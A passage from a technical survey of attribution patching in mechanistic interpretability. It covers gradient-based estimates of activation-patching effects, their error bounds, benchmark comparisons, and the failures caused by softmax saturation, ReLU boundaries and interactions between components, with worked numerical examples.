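Some metrics make every estimate zero. The best-known example is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the patched model's token probabilities q are from the original probabilities p:

KL = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ).

The KL divergence is zero if q = p and positive otherwise, so the run without a patch is at its minimum. The derivative of KL with respect to the logit of token i is qᵢ − pᵢ, which is zero for every token in that run. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to every earlier activation is also zero.

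If two tokens' logits differ by 2, their probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. A patch that removes the difference makes both probabilities 0.5. The KL divergence rises from 0 to 0.33, but AtP predicts no change. If the metric is the logit difference and the patch acts on it directly, AtP correctly predicts a change of −2.

This matters for finding circuits because Conmy and others had recommended KL divergence for ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery), an alternative to EAP. ACDC can use KL divergence because it patches edges one at a time and measures the actual change. Syed and colleagues instead use task-specific metrics, such as the logit difference.

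### Agreement with activation patching

Syed and colleagues compared the estimates with exact effects on the docstring task, in which a small model must predict the next variable name in a Python function's documentation. The agreement was weak (R² = 0.27). The fitted line had a slope of 0.531, from which they conclude that AtP overestimates effects by about a factor of two.

However, the slope doesn't establish a uniform doubling, because a weak correlation also flattens a fitted line. In ordinary least squares, the slope is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations. An R² of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of 0.52, so the ratio would be about 1.02. If the line was fitted this way, the estimates were about as spread out as the true effects, which suggests that the errors varied widely in size.

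For some of the edges with the largest errors, Syed and colleagues moved the activation from its original value to the contrasting one in small steps and recorded the metric at each step. The curves were concave, so the slope at the start overestimated the total change. All these edges came from the token and position embeddings, so each intermediate step was a weighted average of two embeddings. Syed and colleagues suggest that such an average is an abnormal input for the model.

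Despite these errors, EAP was good at finding circuits. Syed and colleagues tested it on three tasks whose circuits researchers had already worked out: IOI, the docstring task, and completing a range of years with a later year. For each method, they plotted how many of the circuit's edges it recovered against how many other edges it included. EAP had the largest area under this curve on two tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence had the largest on the third.

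The two findings are compatible because the second test depends only on how EAP ranks the edges. Suppose five edges have true effects of 3, 2, 1, 0 and 0, and the first three form the circuit. If the estimates are 3, 2, 5, 0.5 and 0, R² is only 0.26, but the three edges with the highest estimates are still the circuit edges. Without the third edge, R² would be 0.98. On the IOI task, where the scores of circuit edges spread further from zero, only six edges outside the circuit had scores beyond ±0.25.

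The reference circuits also differ from a list of edges with large exact effects. Researchers assembled them by hand, and Syed and colleagues acknowledge that they are imperfect. ACDC also removes edges as it goes, so its measurement for one edge depends on which others it has already removed. A method can therefore measure every effect exactly and still recover the reference circuit less well than a method that estimates the effects.

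### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Another test is to run the circuit and check whether it behaves like the model. *MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) standardizes this test. Its circuit track uses IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B.

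To test a circuit C, the benchmark replaces everything outside it with activations from the contrasting input. It then measures m, the logit difference between the answers to the two inputs, and calculates the circuit's faithfulness:

f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)].

Here N is the full model and ∅ is the empty circuit, in which every component takes its contrasting activation. If the logit difference is 4 for the full model, −2 for the empty circuit and 2.5 for the circuit, then f = 4.5/6 = 0.75.

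Each method supplies a series of circuits Cₖ, where k is the largest fraction of the model's edges that the circuit may contain. The benchmark then computes two scores:

- The integrated circuit performance ratio, CPR = ∫₀¹ f(Cₖ) dk, where higher is better.
- The integrated circuit-model distance, CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk, where zero is best.

In practice, the program approximates the integrals by measuring f at about ten circuit sizes, starting from 0.1% of the edges. If f were 0.5 for every circuit up to half the model's size and 1.2 for every larger one, CPR would be 0.85 and CMD would be 0.35. CPR rewards circuits that perform better than the full model, whereas CMD penalizes them. CPR is therefore suited to finding components that support a behaviour, and CMD to explaining the whole behaviour, including components that work against it.

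Edin and colleagues object that CMD doesn't serve this second purpose well. A method that correctly gives a component a large negative score will include that component in its small circuits, which lowers f and raises CMD. The objection is fair for small circuits, but leaving such components out of a circuit can push f above 1, which also raises CMD.

Exact edge patching was computationally feasible for only three combinations of model and task. The table compares it with EAP and with a hybrid method from a 2025 competition on the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the hybrid, which averages the scores of EAP, two variants that use integrated gradients, and a method that learns which edges to remove.

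| Score and method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMD: exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| CMD: EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| CMD: hybrid | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| CPR: exact edge patching | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| CPR: EAP | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| CPR: hybrid | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |

Measured by CMD, EAP nearly matches exact patching on GPT-2 and is much better on Qwen. Measured by CPR, exact patching is clearly better on IOI and ties with EAP on multiple choice. The two scores must come from different circuits, because a single series can't have a CPR further from 1 than its CMD. The methods presumably select edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD. The approximation therefore seems to hurt results more when the aim is to find the edges that improve performance.

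Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to implement a known IOI circuit and measured how well each method ranked its edges. On a scale where 1 is perfect, exact patching scored 0.28, EAP scored 0.73, and a random ranking scored 0.44. They offer two reasons why exact patching can do worse than an approximation. They ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, and it tests one edge at a time, while a circuit requires patching thousands of edges together. EAP also scores edges one at a time, so the second reason can explain why exact patching fails but not why EAP does better.

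### Two robot models

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) show how much the agreement can vary between models in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*. They tested π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They altered the instruction in five ways: replacing words with synonyms or with more general terms, reversing directions such as "left", naming objects that weren't in the scene, and deleting the whole text. They measured the squared error between the model's prediction and a recorded demonstration.

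They patched the output of the attention block in selected layers of the part that generates movements, and correlated the exact effects with the AtP estimates:

| Model | Pearson correlation | Spearman rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| π0.5 | 0.089 (p = 0.490) | 0.097 (p = 0.448) |

AtP's estimates were excellent for GR00T N1.7. For π0.5, neither correlation was significant, so AtP failed even to rank the layers. This failure is more serious than on the docstring task, where the ranking was still useful.

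Instructions with reversed directions caused the largest disagreements between AtP and exact patching in π0.5. In four layers, AtP estimated effects between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while exact patching found negative effects at least 38 times as large in magnitude. Wulff and Cangelosi suspect a threshold or saturation. Leaving out these instructions raised the rank correlation to 0.251, which they interpret as better agreement, but it still wasn't significant at the 5% level (p = 0.067). The Pearson correlation barely changed, to 0.097.

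The cause of the difference between the models is unclear. GR00T N1.7 receives the instruction through separate attention layers, whereas π0.5 shares its attention with the underlying language model, but they also differ in many other ways. The type of activation can't be the whole explanation, because both models were patched in the same place.

### Filtering followed by exact checks

Since AtP can be this far off, most researchers use it to decide what to measure. Kramár and colleagues rank the nodes by the absolute value of their AtP estimates, then run activation patching on them, starting with the largest. Checking the first 1,000 of Chinchilla's 2.7 billion neuron nodes would bring the total compute to about 1,004 forward passes.

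If AtP overestimates an unimportant node, finding the mistake takes only one forward pass, but an important node that AtP underestimates may never rank high enough to be checked. For π0.5 with reversed directions, an AtP filter would have ranked some of the layers with the largest effects near the bottom.

Kramár and colleagues tested the procedure on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. For each method, they counted the forward passes needed to find and check the K nodes with the largest true effects. AtP needed far fewer passes than patching nodes in random order, patching them in blocks, or estimating their effects from random subsets. It was only somewhat less effective when the two texts were unrelated, so that a patch changed much more than one detail. They didn't report how closely the estimates matched the sizes of the effects, because checking a node gives its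 exact effect.

AtP* proposes a statistical bound for the nodes below the cutoff. The method repeatedly patches a random subset of nodes together and records the effect on the metric. It estimates each node's effect by taking the average effect of the subsets that contain the node and subtracting the average effect of those that don't. A significance test then gives an upper limit on how large any missed effect could be, at a confidence level such as 99%. The bound assumes that the effects of patched nodes roughly add up, so it is less trustworthy where nodes interact strongly.

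Backup heads complicate using activation patching as the final check. Nanda found that AtP can flag a head as important even when its backups compensate for its loss. The compensation involves nonlinear changes that cancel over the full step but not at its start, where AtP takes the gradient. He considers this an advantage because the head does matter in the intact model. But the estimate may have the wrong sign, and a researcher who discards every node that activation patching doesn't confirm will still discard the head.

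Exact methods can also refine a whole circuit. On the docstring task, Syed and colleagues used EAP to remove most edges and then ran ACDC on the rest, which recovered the known circuit better than EAP alone. Errors may also be concentrated in a few components, where a few exact measurements could remove most of them. In one test on GPT-2, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found 80% of the error in four components.

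When a model has only a few dozen components to test, such as the layers of a robot model, patching them all takes little compute, so the filter is unnecessary. Kramár and colleagues likewise recommend AtP mainly for heads and neurons, which are numerous and small, and ordinary patching for whole layers.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

AtP also works on features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a model that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. With feature k active at strength fₖ and pointing in direction dₖ, the activation is

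a = b + Σₖ fₖdₖ + e,

where b is a constant vector and e is the part that the SAE fails to reproduce. Changing feature k to its contrasting strength fₖ′ moves a by (fₖ′ − fₖ)dₖ, so the estimate is

Δ̂ₖ = (fₖ′ − fₖ)(dₖ·∇M).

Suppose the gradient is (2, −1). A feature with direction (1, 0) that falls from 3 to 0 scores −3·2 = −6. A feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) that rises from 0 to 5 scores 5·0.4 = 2. All the feature scores, plus (e′ − e)·∇M for the error, add up to the estimate for the whole activation. If the SAE reconstructs the activation poorly, much of the total may come from the error term and remain unexplained.

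Marks and colleagues (2025) used SAE features as the nodes of circuits. Wulff and Cangelosi credit this with making circuits more detailed, but say it creates far too many nodes for direct interventions. That is true of the dictionary as a whole, but a feature that is inactive on both inputs has a patch direction of zero and needs no test. Kramár and colleagues cite SAEs with 10 to 20 active features at each token position in a layer of 500 neurons. With so few active features, patching features exactly could take 20 to 50 times less compute than patching neurons exactly. They caution that it isn't known whether SAEs for the largest models can be this sparse and still reconstruct the activations well enough.

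## How large the error is and what it depends on

The error of attribution patching is the true effect of a patch minus the linear estimate, E = Δ − Δ̂. By Taylor's theorem, it consists of a quadratic term and a remainder, which Zhang and Wang write as Φ:

E = ½ δᵀHδ + Φ(δ).

From this they derive a bound on the remainder and a score that flags unreliable estimates.

### The quadratic term and the cubic bound

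The error is easiest to understand along the straight line from a to a + δ. Let m(t) = M(a + tδ), with t running from 0 to 1. The linear estimate is then m′(0), the quadratic term is ½m″(0), and the exact error is

E = ∫₀¹ (1 − t) m″(t) dt.

Curvature near the start of the path has the most weight because a change of slope there affects the rest of the path. If the curvature is constant, the integral equals the quadratic term. Any difference between them comes from changes in the curvature along the path.

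To bound the remainder, Zhang and Wang make two assumptions. M must have continuous second derivatives around the line segment, and the Hessian must change at a limited rate, so that at a + tδ it differs from H by at most L₃t‖δ‖. This limits the change in m″ to L₃t‖δ‖³. Since the integral of (1 − t)t is 1/6,

|Φ(δ)| ≤ L₃‖δ‖³/6.

The third derivatives of the activation functions GELU and SiLU are at most 0.78 and 0.31 in absolute value. Softmax is smooth, and so is normalization unless it divides by a number near zero. So some L₃ exists for each patch, but it may be large because curvature can multiply from layer to layer. Zhang and Wang do not prove a bound for a whole transformer.

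For the sigmoid M = σ(a) at a = 2 with δ = −2, the slope is 0.105, so the linear estimate is −0.210. The second derivative is −0.080, which gives a quadratic term of −0.160. The true change is −0.381, so the remainder after both terms is −0.011. The smallest L₃ that satisfies the assumption on this path is 0.040, which bounds the remainder at 0.053, about five times its actual size.

In a real network, L₃ has to be estimated, so the bound is a rough guide to the size of the remainder rather than a guarantee. Zhang and Wang computed Hessian-vector products at the start, middle and end of each patch and used the fastest change they found as the estimate. The resulting bound held for 82% of the 2,877 combinations of head and prompt in GPT-2, and for 95% of 4,152 in Gemma-2-2B. The median bound was 3.4 times the actual remainder in GPT-2 and 7.6 times in Gemma. The bound always holds with the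 true L₃, so where it failed, a faster change must have occurred between the three points. In GPT-2 the failures were concentrated in the first layer, where the median estimate of L₃ was more than 30 times as high as in the middle layers.

### The reliability score

The same quadratic term means different things for a large estimate and a small one, so Zhang and Wang divide by the estimate:

R̃ = |δᵀHδ| / (2|∇M·δ|).

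When R̃ is near 1, the error may be as large as the estimate. Dividing by the true effect would be more natural, but computing it takes the forward pass that attribution patching is meant to avoid. If neither the estimate nor the quadratic term is zero, the relative error |E|/|Δ̂| lies between (1 − α)R̃ and (1 + α)R̃, where α = L₃‖δ‖³/(3|δᵀHδ|). In the sigmoid example, R̃ = 0.76 and α = ⅓, so the bounds are 0.51 and 1.02, and the actual relative error is 0.81.

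Other patches of the same function show what the score can miss:

| Patch of σ | Linear estimate | Quadratic term | True change | R̃ | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 0 | −0.210 | −0.160 | −0.381 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| 0 to 2 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.381 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 8 to 0 | −0.003 | −0.011 | −0.500 | 4.0 | 185 |

The curvature of σ is zero at a = 0, so R̃ is zero for the patch from 0 to 2 even though the estimate is 31% too high. For the patch from 8 to 0, which starts in a saturated region, R̃ is large enough to show clearly that the estimate is unreliable, but it is much smaller than the actual error.

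### Measured errors

Zhang and Wang measured the error on three tasks: IOI, factual completion, and Greater-Than, in which the model completes a range of years with a later year. Their main measure covers the five components with the largest true effects. It takes the mean absolute error on these five and divides by the range of true effects over all components. If the effects run from −1 to 3 and the five errors average 0.8, the result is 20%. Attribution patching had these top-5 errors, in percent:

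| Model | IOI | Greater-Than | Factual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 18.07 | 44.06 | |
| Pythia-410M | 22.34 | 35.68 | 68.65 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.80 | | 41.57 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16.53 | 7.41 | 51.71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.78 | 19.51 | 53.19 |
| Gemma-2-9B | | | 60.82 |

The lowest figure, 7.41%, is also the most doubtful, because the task needs each two-digit year to be a single token. Zhang and Wang note that Gemma's tokenizer splits these years.

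The error depends more on the task than on the model, and larger models don't have consistently smaller errors. However, the tasks also differ in how the contrasting input was made. The IOI input swaps the names, while the inputs for the other tasks replace the third token with a random one, which may push the activations further from those the model normally computes. All these models date from 2019 to 2024.

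The error also depends on what the patch replaces. Median errors over all components and prompts, now relative to each component's own effect, were:

| Activation | Median error |
|---|---|
| Attention head outputs (four models) | 4.1–7.4% |
| MLP neurons after the activation function (two Pythia models) | 4.3–6.2% |
| MLP neurons before the activation function (three models) | 32.8–35.4% |
| Whole residual stream (two models) | 42.1–45.4% |

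This agrees with Nanda's finding that the estimates are good for heads and bad for the residual stream. Even with a median error of 5%, the estimate for an important head can be badly wrong. In GPT-2, head 11 of layer 4 helps the model detect repeated names in IOI. Its true effect is 0.765, the seventh largest of 144, but attribution patching estimates it at 0.174 and ranks it 27th. Zhang and Wang report that underestimates like this tend to occur in heads with large activations, where swapping the names produces a large δ. R̃ is 1.32 for this head, high enough to have flagged it.

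### Local and network curvature

Zhang and Wang conclude that the response of the later network causes most of the error, and the nonlinearity of the patched component causes little. For MLP neurons with input z, they compared the curvature of the metric, |d²M/dz²|, with the curvature of the activation function alone, |g″(z)|. Across three model families, the metric's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two had a correlation of only 0.04. Adding ½g″(z)δ² to the estimate as a correction produced errors above 750%, far larger than those of the uncorrected estimate.

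This shows that g″(z) is no substitute for the network-level term, but it doesn't show that the activation function contributes little to the error. Write h = g(z) for the neuron's output. By the chain rule,

d²M/dz² = (dM/dh)·g″(z) + (d²M/dh²)·g′(z)².

The failed correction leaves out dM/dh, which converts a change in the neuron's output into a change in the metric. If two neurons both have g″(z) = 0.5 but dM/dh is 2 for one and −0.1 for the other, the first term is 1 and −0.05, respectively. The correlation can therefore be low even if everything after the neuron is linear.

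The median errors suggest that the activation function g matters a great deal. Replacing a neuron's input has the same true effect as replacing its output, because the input determines the output. The two estimates differ only in that the one for the input also linearizes g. In Pythia-2.8B, the median error was 35.4% for inputs and 6.2% for outputs, so most of the error for inputs must come from linearizing g. Zhang and Wang's conclusion does hold for the outputs of attention heads, where no local nonlinearity remains and any error must arise downstream.

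### How well the score finds bad estimates

Zhang and Wang tested R̃ on 3,600 attention heads and MLP neurons in Pythia-410M. Its rank correlation with the true relative error was 0.48. They counted an estimate as failed if its error exceeded 50%. The area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a failed estimate has a higher R̃ than a sound one, was 0.70, compared with a chance level of 0.5. A threshold of R̃ > 0.3 caught 89% of the failures but flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had failed. The threshold is useful for choosing which components to measure exactly, since it rules out 60% of them and misses 11% of the failures.

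The threshold figures are hard to reconcile with an AUC of 0.70. They imply that about 16% of the estimates failed and that 31% of the sound ones exceeded the threshold. Of all pairs of one failed and one sound estimate, the threshold alone therefore puts 62% in the right order and 3% in the wrong order. If R̃ ordered the remaining 35% at random, the AUC would be 0.79. For an AUC of 0.70, R̃ would have to order about three quarters of them wrongly. The threshold figures and the AUC may come from different samples.

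Zhang and Wang also report an AUC above 0.97 for most components, but this claim covers only the upper three quartiles when components are ranked by the size of the patch or by the size of the true effect. They don't explain the gap between 0.97 and 0.70 in their appendices, but one likely reason is that the lowest quartile is left out. A small true effect easily produces a large relative error, so many of the failures may lie in that quartile, where the estimate in the denominator of R̃ is also close to zero. The samples may differ as well, since Zhang and Wang report in an appendix that the 0.3 threshold flags 7.0% of Pythia-410M's components instead of 40%.

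For someone screening a model, 0.70 is the safer figure. The patch sizes are available in advance, but sorting components by their true effects requires the exact measurements that the score is meant to replace.

### ReLU and top-k functions

The analysis so far fails for ReLU, which has no curvature except at zero, where its slope jumps. If M = ReLU(a), with a = 1 and δ = −3, the linear estimate of the change in M is −3, but the true change is −1. The Hessian at a = 1 is zero, so R̃ is also zero, and a correction by Hessian-vector product would not change the estimate.

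The error comes entirely from crossing the boundary. If the slope of m(t) jumps by sₖ at each point tₖ along the patch, then

E = Σₖ (1 − tₖ) sₖ.

This is the earlier integral with all the curvature concentrated at single points. In the example, the slope jumps from −3 to 0 at t = ⅓, so the error is ⅔·3 = 2. A patch that stops before the first boundary has no error, and the error then grows in proportion to the distance past that boundary.

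Smooth functions can behave almost the same way if the patch is large. GELU satisfies both of Zhang and Wang's assumptions, but for a patch from 4 to −4, the estimate is −8.00 and the true change is −4. The curve is nearly straight at z = 4, so R̃ is only 0.0075, although the error is half the size of the estimate. The cubic bound still holds, but with L₃ = 0.78 it limits the remainder only to 66.

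Top-k functions, which keep the k largest entries of a vector and set the others to zero, are worse because their output itself jumps. Some SAEs use them, and mixture-of-experts models use a similar selection to decide which blocks process a token. Suppose k = 1, the entries are 5 and 4, and M is the first output minus the second, so M = 5. According to the gradient, lowering the first entry to 3 should reduce M by 2. But the function now keeps only the second entry, so M falls to −4, a change of −9. Near a tie, even a tiny patch can have a large effect, so the error has no bound that shrinks with ‖δ‖.

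Zhang and Wang leave the effect of ReLU and top-k encoders to future work. They did test features from JumpReLU SAEs, which set a feature to zero below a threshold. In two layers of GPT-2, the estimates for about 2,500 features per layer had correlations above 0.999 with the exact effects. This is encouraging for features, but the test probably didn't measure the effect of the threshold, because patching a feature's strength changes the activation along the feature's direction after the encoder has run.

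In a deep ReLU network, a large patch crosses many boundaries, most of which probably matter little. *Characterizing stable regions* (2024) compares polytopes, the regions within which an MLP is exactly linear, with regions of activation space in which a transformer's output stays nearly the same. The stable regions appear to be much larger.

### Several components patched together

So far, each error has belonged to one component patched alone. Running a circuit involves patching many components together, and this adds errors that no single-component test can reveal. For components in the same layer, with patches δᵢ, the joint effect up to second order is

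Σᵢ ∇ᵢM·δᵢ + ½ Σᵢ δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ.

The block Hᵢⱼ contains the second derivatives with respect to one entry from component i and one from component j. Patching each component separately captures the middle sum but not the last sum, which contains the interactions between components.

The sigmoid example shows how large the interactions can be. Let M = σ(a₁ + a₂), with both activations at 1 and a patch value of 0 for each. Patching either activation alone changes M by −0.150, while the linear estimate is −0.105. The two single effects add up to −0.299, but patching both activations together changes M by −0.381. Adding the exact single effects therefore leaves out −0.081 of the joint effect.

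With more components, the error comes almost entirely from their interactions. Suppose that 100 activations of 0.02 each make up the same total of 2. Each estimate is then within 1% of the truth, with R̃ below 0.01, but the estimates still add up to −0.210 and the joint effect is still −0.381. This may partly explain why the median error is about 5% for heads and over 40% for the residual stream, which is the sum of many components' outputs.

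According to *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, accurate estimates for single components don't guarantee that a circuit is faithful. The paper also reports that the errors of different components on the same prompt tend to have the same sign. Such errors accumulate when the estimates are added up, but their regularity also makes them easier to correct.

Components in different layers can interact even if the network is linear. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that adjacent layers systematically counteract each other's contributions to the residual stream in five of seven major open models. Suppose a layer adds 4 to the stream, the next layer responds by subtracting 2, and both contributions are 0 on the contrasting input. Patching the first layer alone changes the result by −2, because the second layer's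 correction disappears too. Patching the second alone changes it by +2. Attribution patching would get both of these effects exactly right, but they add up to 0, while patching both layers together changes the result by −2.

Changing a real input alters activations at many positions at once. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026), Hu, Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B six rewrites of each of 399 multiple-choice questions it had answered correctly. Of the 2,394 rewrites, 193 led to a wrong answer. Hu and colleagues tried to predict these failures with a linear estimate of how much each rewrite would reduce the correct option's lead over each of the other options. They took the gradient at the last token position, halfway through the network.

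The estimated reduction was almost never large enough to eliminate the lead. It ranked the rewrites by risk with an AUC of 0.683, compared with 0.869 for the size of the original lead, which requires no gradient. Curvature explains only part of this, because the estimate covers one position and the rewrite affects many others. Hu and colleagues also integrated the gradient along the path of a patch. This described the patch's effect better than a single gradient did, but a larger discrepancy remained between the patch's effect and that of the whole rewrite.

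### Activation plateaus

Researchers can test how far an activation can move before the response stops being linear by moving it gradually toward its value on another input and recording what happens in later layers. *Activation plateaus*, a 2025 post by Shinkle and Heimersheim, describes a common pattern in which the later activations change little for most of the way and then shift suddenly. Heimersheim and Mendel had studied these plateaus in GPT-2 in a 2024 *Interim research report*.

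The gradient at the starting point is misleading when that point lies on a plateau. For example, as a goes from 0 to 1, M = σ(10a − 5) rises by 0.987, nearly all of it around the midpoint, but the linear estimate from the slope at a = 0 is only 0.066. R̃ is 4.9, which would flag this estimate, but adding the quadratic term raises it to just 0.39.

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, measured the slope along circular paths in several models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3. They rotated an activation through a full circle, keeping its length constant, and computed how fast the activation several layers later moved. This speed is the length of the vector obtained by multiplying the Jacobian by the direction of movement. It was low around activations from real text and peaked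 about 90° away. On a circle through two real activations, a ridge of high speed separated them. Artificial activations with similar statistics had no such ridge between them, and the height of the ridge distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with an AUC between 0.938 and 0.996.

A patch from one real activation to another therefore tends to start where the Jacobian is small and pass through a region where it is much larger. That would make linear estimates too low, although Syed and colleagues found the opposite for patches to embeddings. Plateau experiments usually move the entire residual stream at one position, so their results apply better to patches to the stream than to patches to a single head, which move the stream much less. MLP layers seem to cause most of the plateau effect. Shinkle notes that softmax attention could produce plateaus in principle but didn't cause the ones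 found in real models.

The length of a plateau depends on the direction. Early experiments in GPT-2 found that moving toward another real activation changed the output sooner than moving in a random direction. Lee (2024) later found that some of these comparisons were flawed because their random directions involved subtracting the original activation. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) introduced better comparisons, in which the errors of SAE reconstructions no longer had an unusually large effect on the output.

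Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, used stricter controls and six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They rotated the activation at an early layer toward a direction that represents a concept, such as gender or wealth, and recorded the angle at which the response near the end of the network crossed a threshold. They repeated this for mixtures of two concepts and fitted an exponent p to the results. If the response depends on a weighted sum of the squared movements along the two directions, then p = 2. A higher p means a mixture has to move further than either concept alone to cross the threshold.

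In Gemma-2-9B, p averaged 2.42 for concept directions, 2.03 for random directions and 2.05 for differences between random pairs of real activations. The other five models also had values above 2 for concept directions. The practical difference is modest, since at p = 2.4 an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions has to move only about 6% further than at p = 2. But it suggests that the response is no longer linear at that distance. p would be exactly 2 if a single Jacobian described the response and the two concepts moved the later activations at right angles to each other.

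*Features that Make a Difference* (2024) is more favourable, concluding that gradients are accurate at the relevant scales. From layer 3 of GPT-2 onward, it found steeper slopes toward other real activations than in random directions, which matches the earlier results for finite moves. This match shows that gradients can identify the more sensitive directions. But the comparison involves only slopes, so it doesn't show that gradients predict the size of a finite change. The paper cites Syed and colleagues in support, but their estimates agreed only weakly with the exact effects on the docstring task.

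## Errors from softmax attention, normalization and cancelling paths

In transformers, many errors in linear estimates come from the attention softmax, products of two activations, and normalization. Two methods change the calculation to correct for these errors. AtP*, from Kramár and colleagues, is designed to estimate more accurately the effect of patching one component. GIM, from Edin and colleagues, is designed to estimate the effect of changing many components together. These effects can be very different, which matters when comparing the methods' test results.

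### The softmax Jacobian

For one receiving position, let sⱼ be the score of position j and αⱼ = exp(sⱼ)/Σₖ exp(sₖ) its attention weight. Taking logarithms gives

log αₖ = sₖ − log Σᵢ exp(sᵢ).

The derivative of the right-hand side with respect to sⱼ is 1 − αⱼ if k = j, and −αⱼ otherwise. Multiplying by αₖ turns this into the derivative of the weight itself:

∂αⱼ/∂sⱼ = αⱼ(1 − αⱼ), and ∂αₖ/∂sⱼ = −αₖαⱼ for k ≠ j.

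For weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the Jacobian is

J = [[0.21, −0.14, −0.07], [−0.14, 0.16, −0.02], [−0.07, −0.02, 0.09]].

Each column sums to zero because the weights always add up to one, so any weight that one position gains comes from the others.

Now let gⱼ = ∂M/∂αⱼ be the rate at which the metric changes with the weight on position j. The chain rule gives

∂M/∂sⱼ = αⱼ(gⱼ − ḡ), where ḡ = Σₖ αₖgₖ.

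This gradient is close to zero if position j has almost no weight. It is also close to zero if ḡ is nearly equal to gⱼ, which happens when position j has almost all the weight or shares it with other positions that affect the metric in the same way.

### Saturated attention

When a head attends over two positions, its attention weight on the first is σ(d), where d is the first score minus the second. Suppose a patch moves d from 8 to −2. The weight falls from 0.9997 to 0.12, a change of −0.88. The slope at d = 8 is only 0.0003, so the linear estimate is −0.003, and adding the quadratic Taylor term only brings it to −0.020. If the patch instead moves d from −2 to 8, the linear estimate is 1.05 and the true change is 0.88. The estimate is therefore seriously wrong when attention is saturated in the run that receives the patch.

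The distance a score has to move depends on the logarithm of the weight. Raising the score of a position with weight α by Δs multiplies its odds, α/(1 − α), by exp(Δs). The weight reaches one half when

Δs = log((1 − α)/α) ≈ log(1/α).

An attention weight of α = 0.001 rises to 0.5 if its score increases by Δs = 6.9. The true gain is 0.499, but the linear estimate, α(1 − α)Δs, is 0.007. The gradient is roughly proportional to α, so at α = 0.000001 it is about a thousand times smaller, but the score has to rise by only another 6.9 for the weight to reach 0.5. A tiny gradient is therefore poor evidence that a patch can't redirect a head's attention.

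AtP* recomputes the softmax exactly for queries and keys, and linearizes only what comes after it. To estimate the effect of patching a query, the program combines the query from the contrasting run with the keys from the original run. This gives new weights αⱼ′, and the estimate is

Δ̂ = Σⱼ (αⱼ′ − αⱼ)gⱼ.

If g = (2, 0) in the example above, the estimate is −1.76 instead of −0.007. Patching a query does not change the value vectors, so the head's output is linear in the attention weights, and any remaining error arises later in the network.

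Keys take more work because each key affects the weights at every later position. Recomputing all of them separately for T keys takes on the order of T³ operations per head. Kramár and colleagues reduce this to T² by using the fact that changing one score leaves the other weights in the same proportions to each other. If the patch changes the weight on position t from αₜ to αₜ′, the contribution from one receiving position is

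(αₜ′ − αₜ)/(1 − αₜ) · (gₜ − ḡ).

For example, if the weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, g = (1, 0, 4), and the patch raises the third score by 3, then the third weight rises from 0.1 to 0.69. The formula gives 1.90, while the ordinary gradient gives 0.87.

Correcting all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes, so the total rises from about four forward passes to under six. However, the correction only applies to patches of queries and keys. When the effect of patching an MLP neuron in an earlier layer passes through a saturated head, the estimate still uses the ordinary gradient.

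### Redistribution between similar positions

Edin and colleagues describe a head with attention weights [0.5, 0.5, 0] and values [1, 1, 0]. Its output is 1. Removing either of the first two positions moves its weight to the other, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1. They call this compensation attention self-repair. Removing both leaves only the third position and lowers the output to 0.

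If the metric is the head's output, its gradient with respect to the attention weights is g = (1, 1, 0) and ḡ = 1, so the gradient with respect to all three scores is zero. The first two weights affect the output, but their effects cancel in the softmax Jacobian because raising either one's score takes weight from the other position, which is just as useful.

Their proposition extends this to real softmax weights, which are never exactly zero. Call a position significant if its weight exceeds a threshold ε, and negligible otherwise. If gⱼ is the same for all significant positions, then every significant position satisfies

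|∂M/∂sⱼ| ≤ ε αⱼ Σₖ |gⱼ − gₖ|,

where the sum covers the negligible positions. To prove this, write the gradient as αⱼ Σₖ αₖ(gⱼ − gₖ). The terms for significant positions are zero, and the remaining ones have αₖ ≤ ε. With weights of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, the gradient for the first score is 0.495·0.01 = 0.005, which equals the bound for ε = 0.01.

The bound can be loose for long prompts. With 1,000 negligible positions, ε = 0.01 and differences of 1, the bound is 10αⱼ, but the actual gradient can't exceed αⱼ because the weights add up to one. The gradient is small only if the negligible positions have little weight in total.

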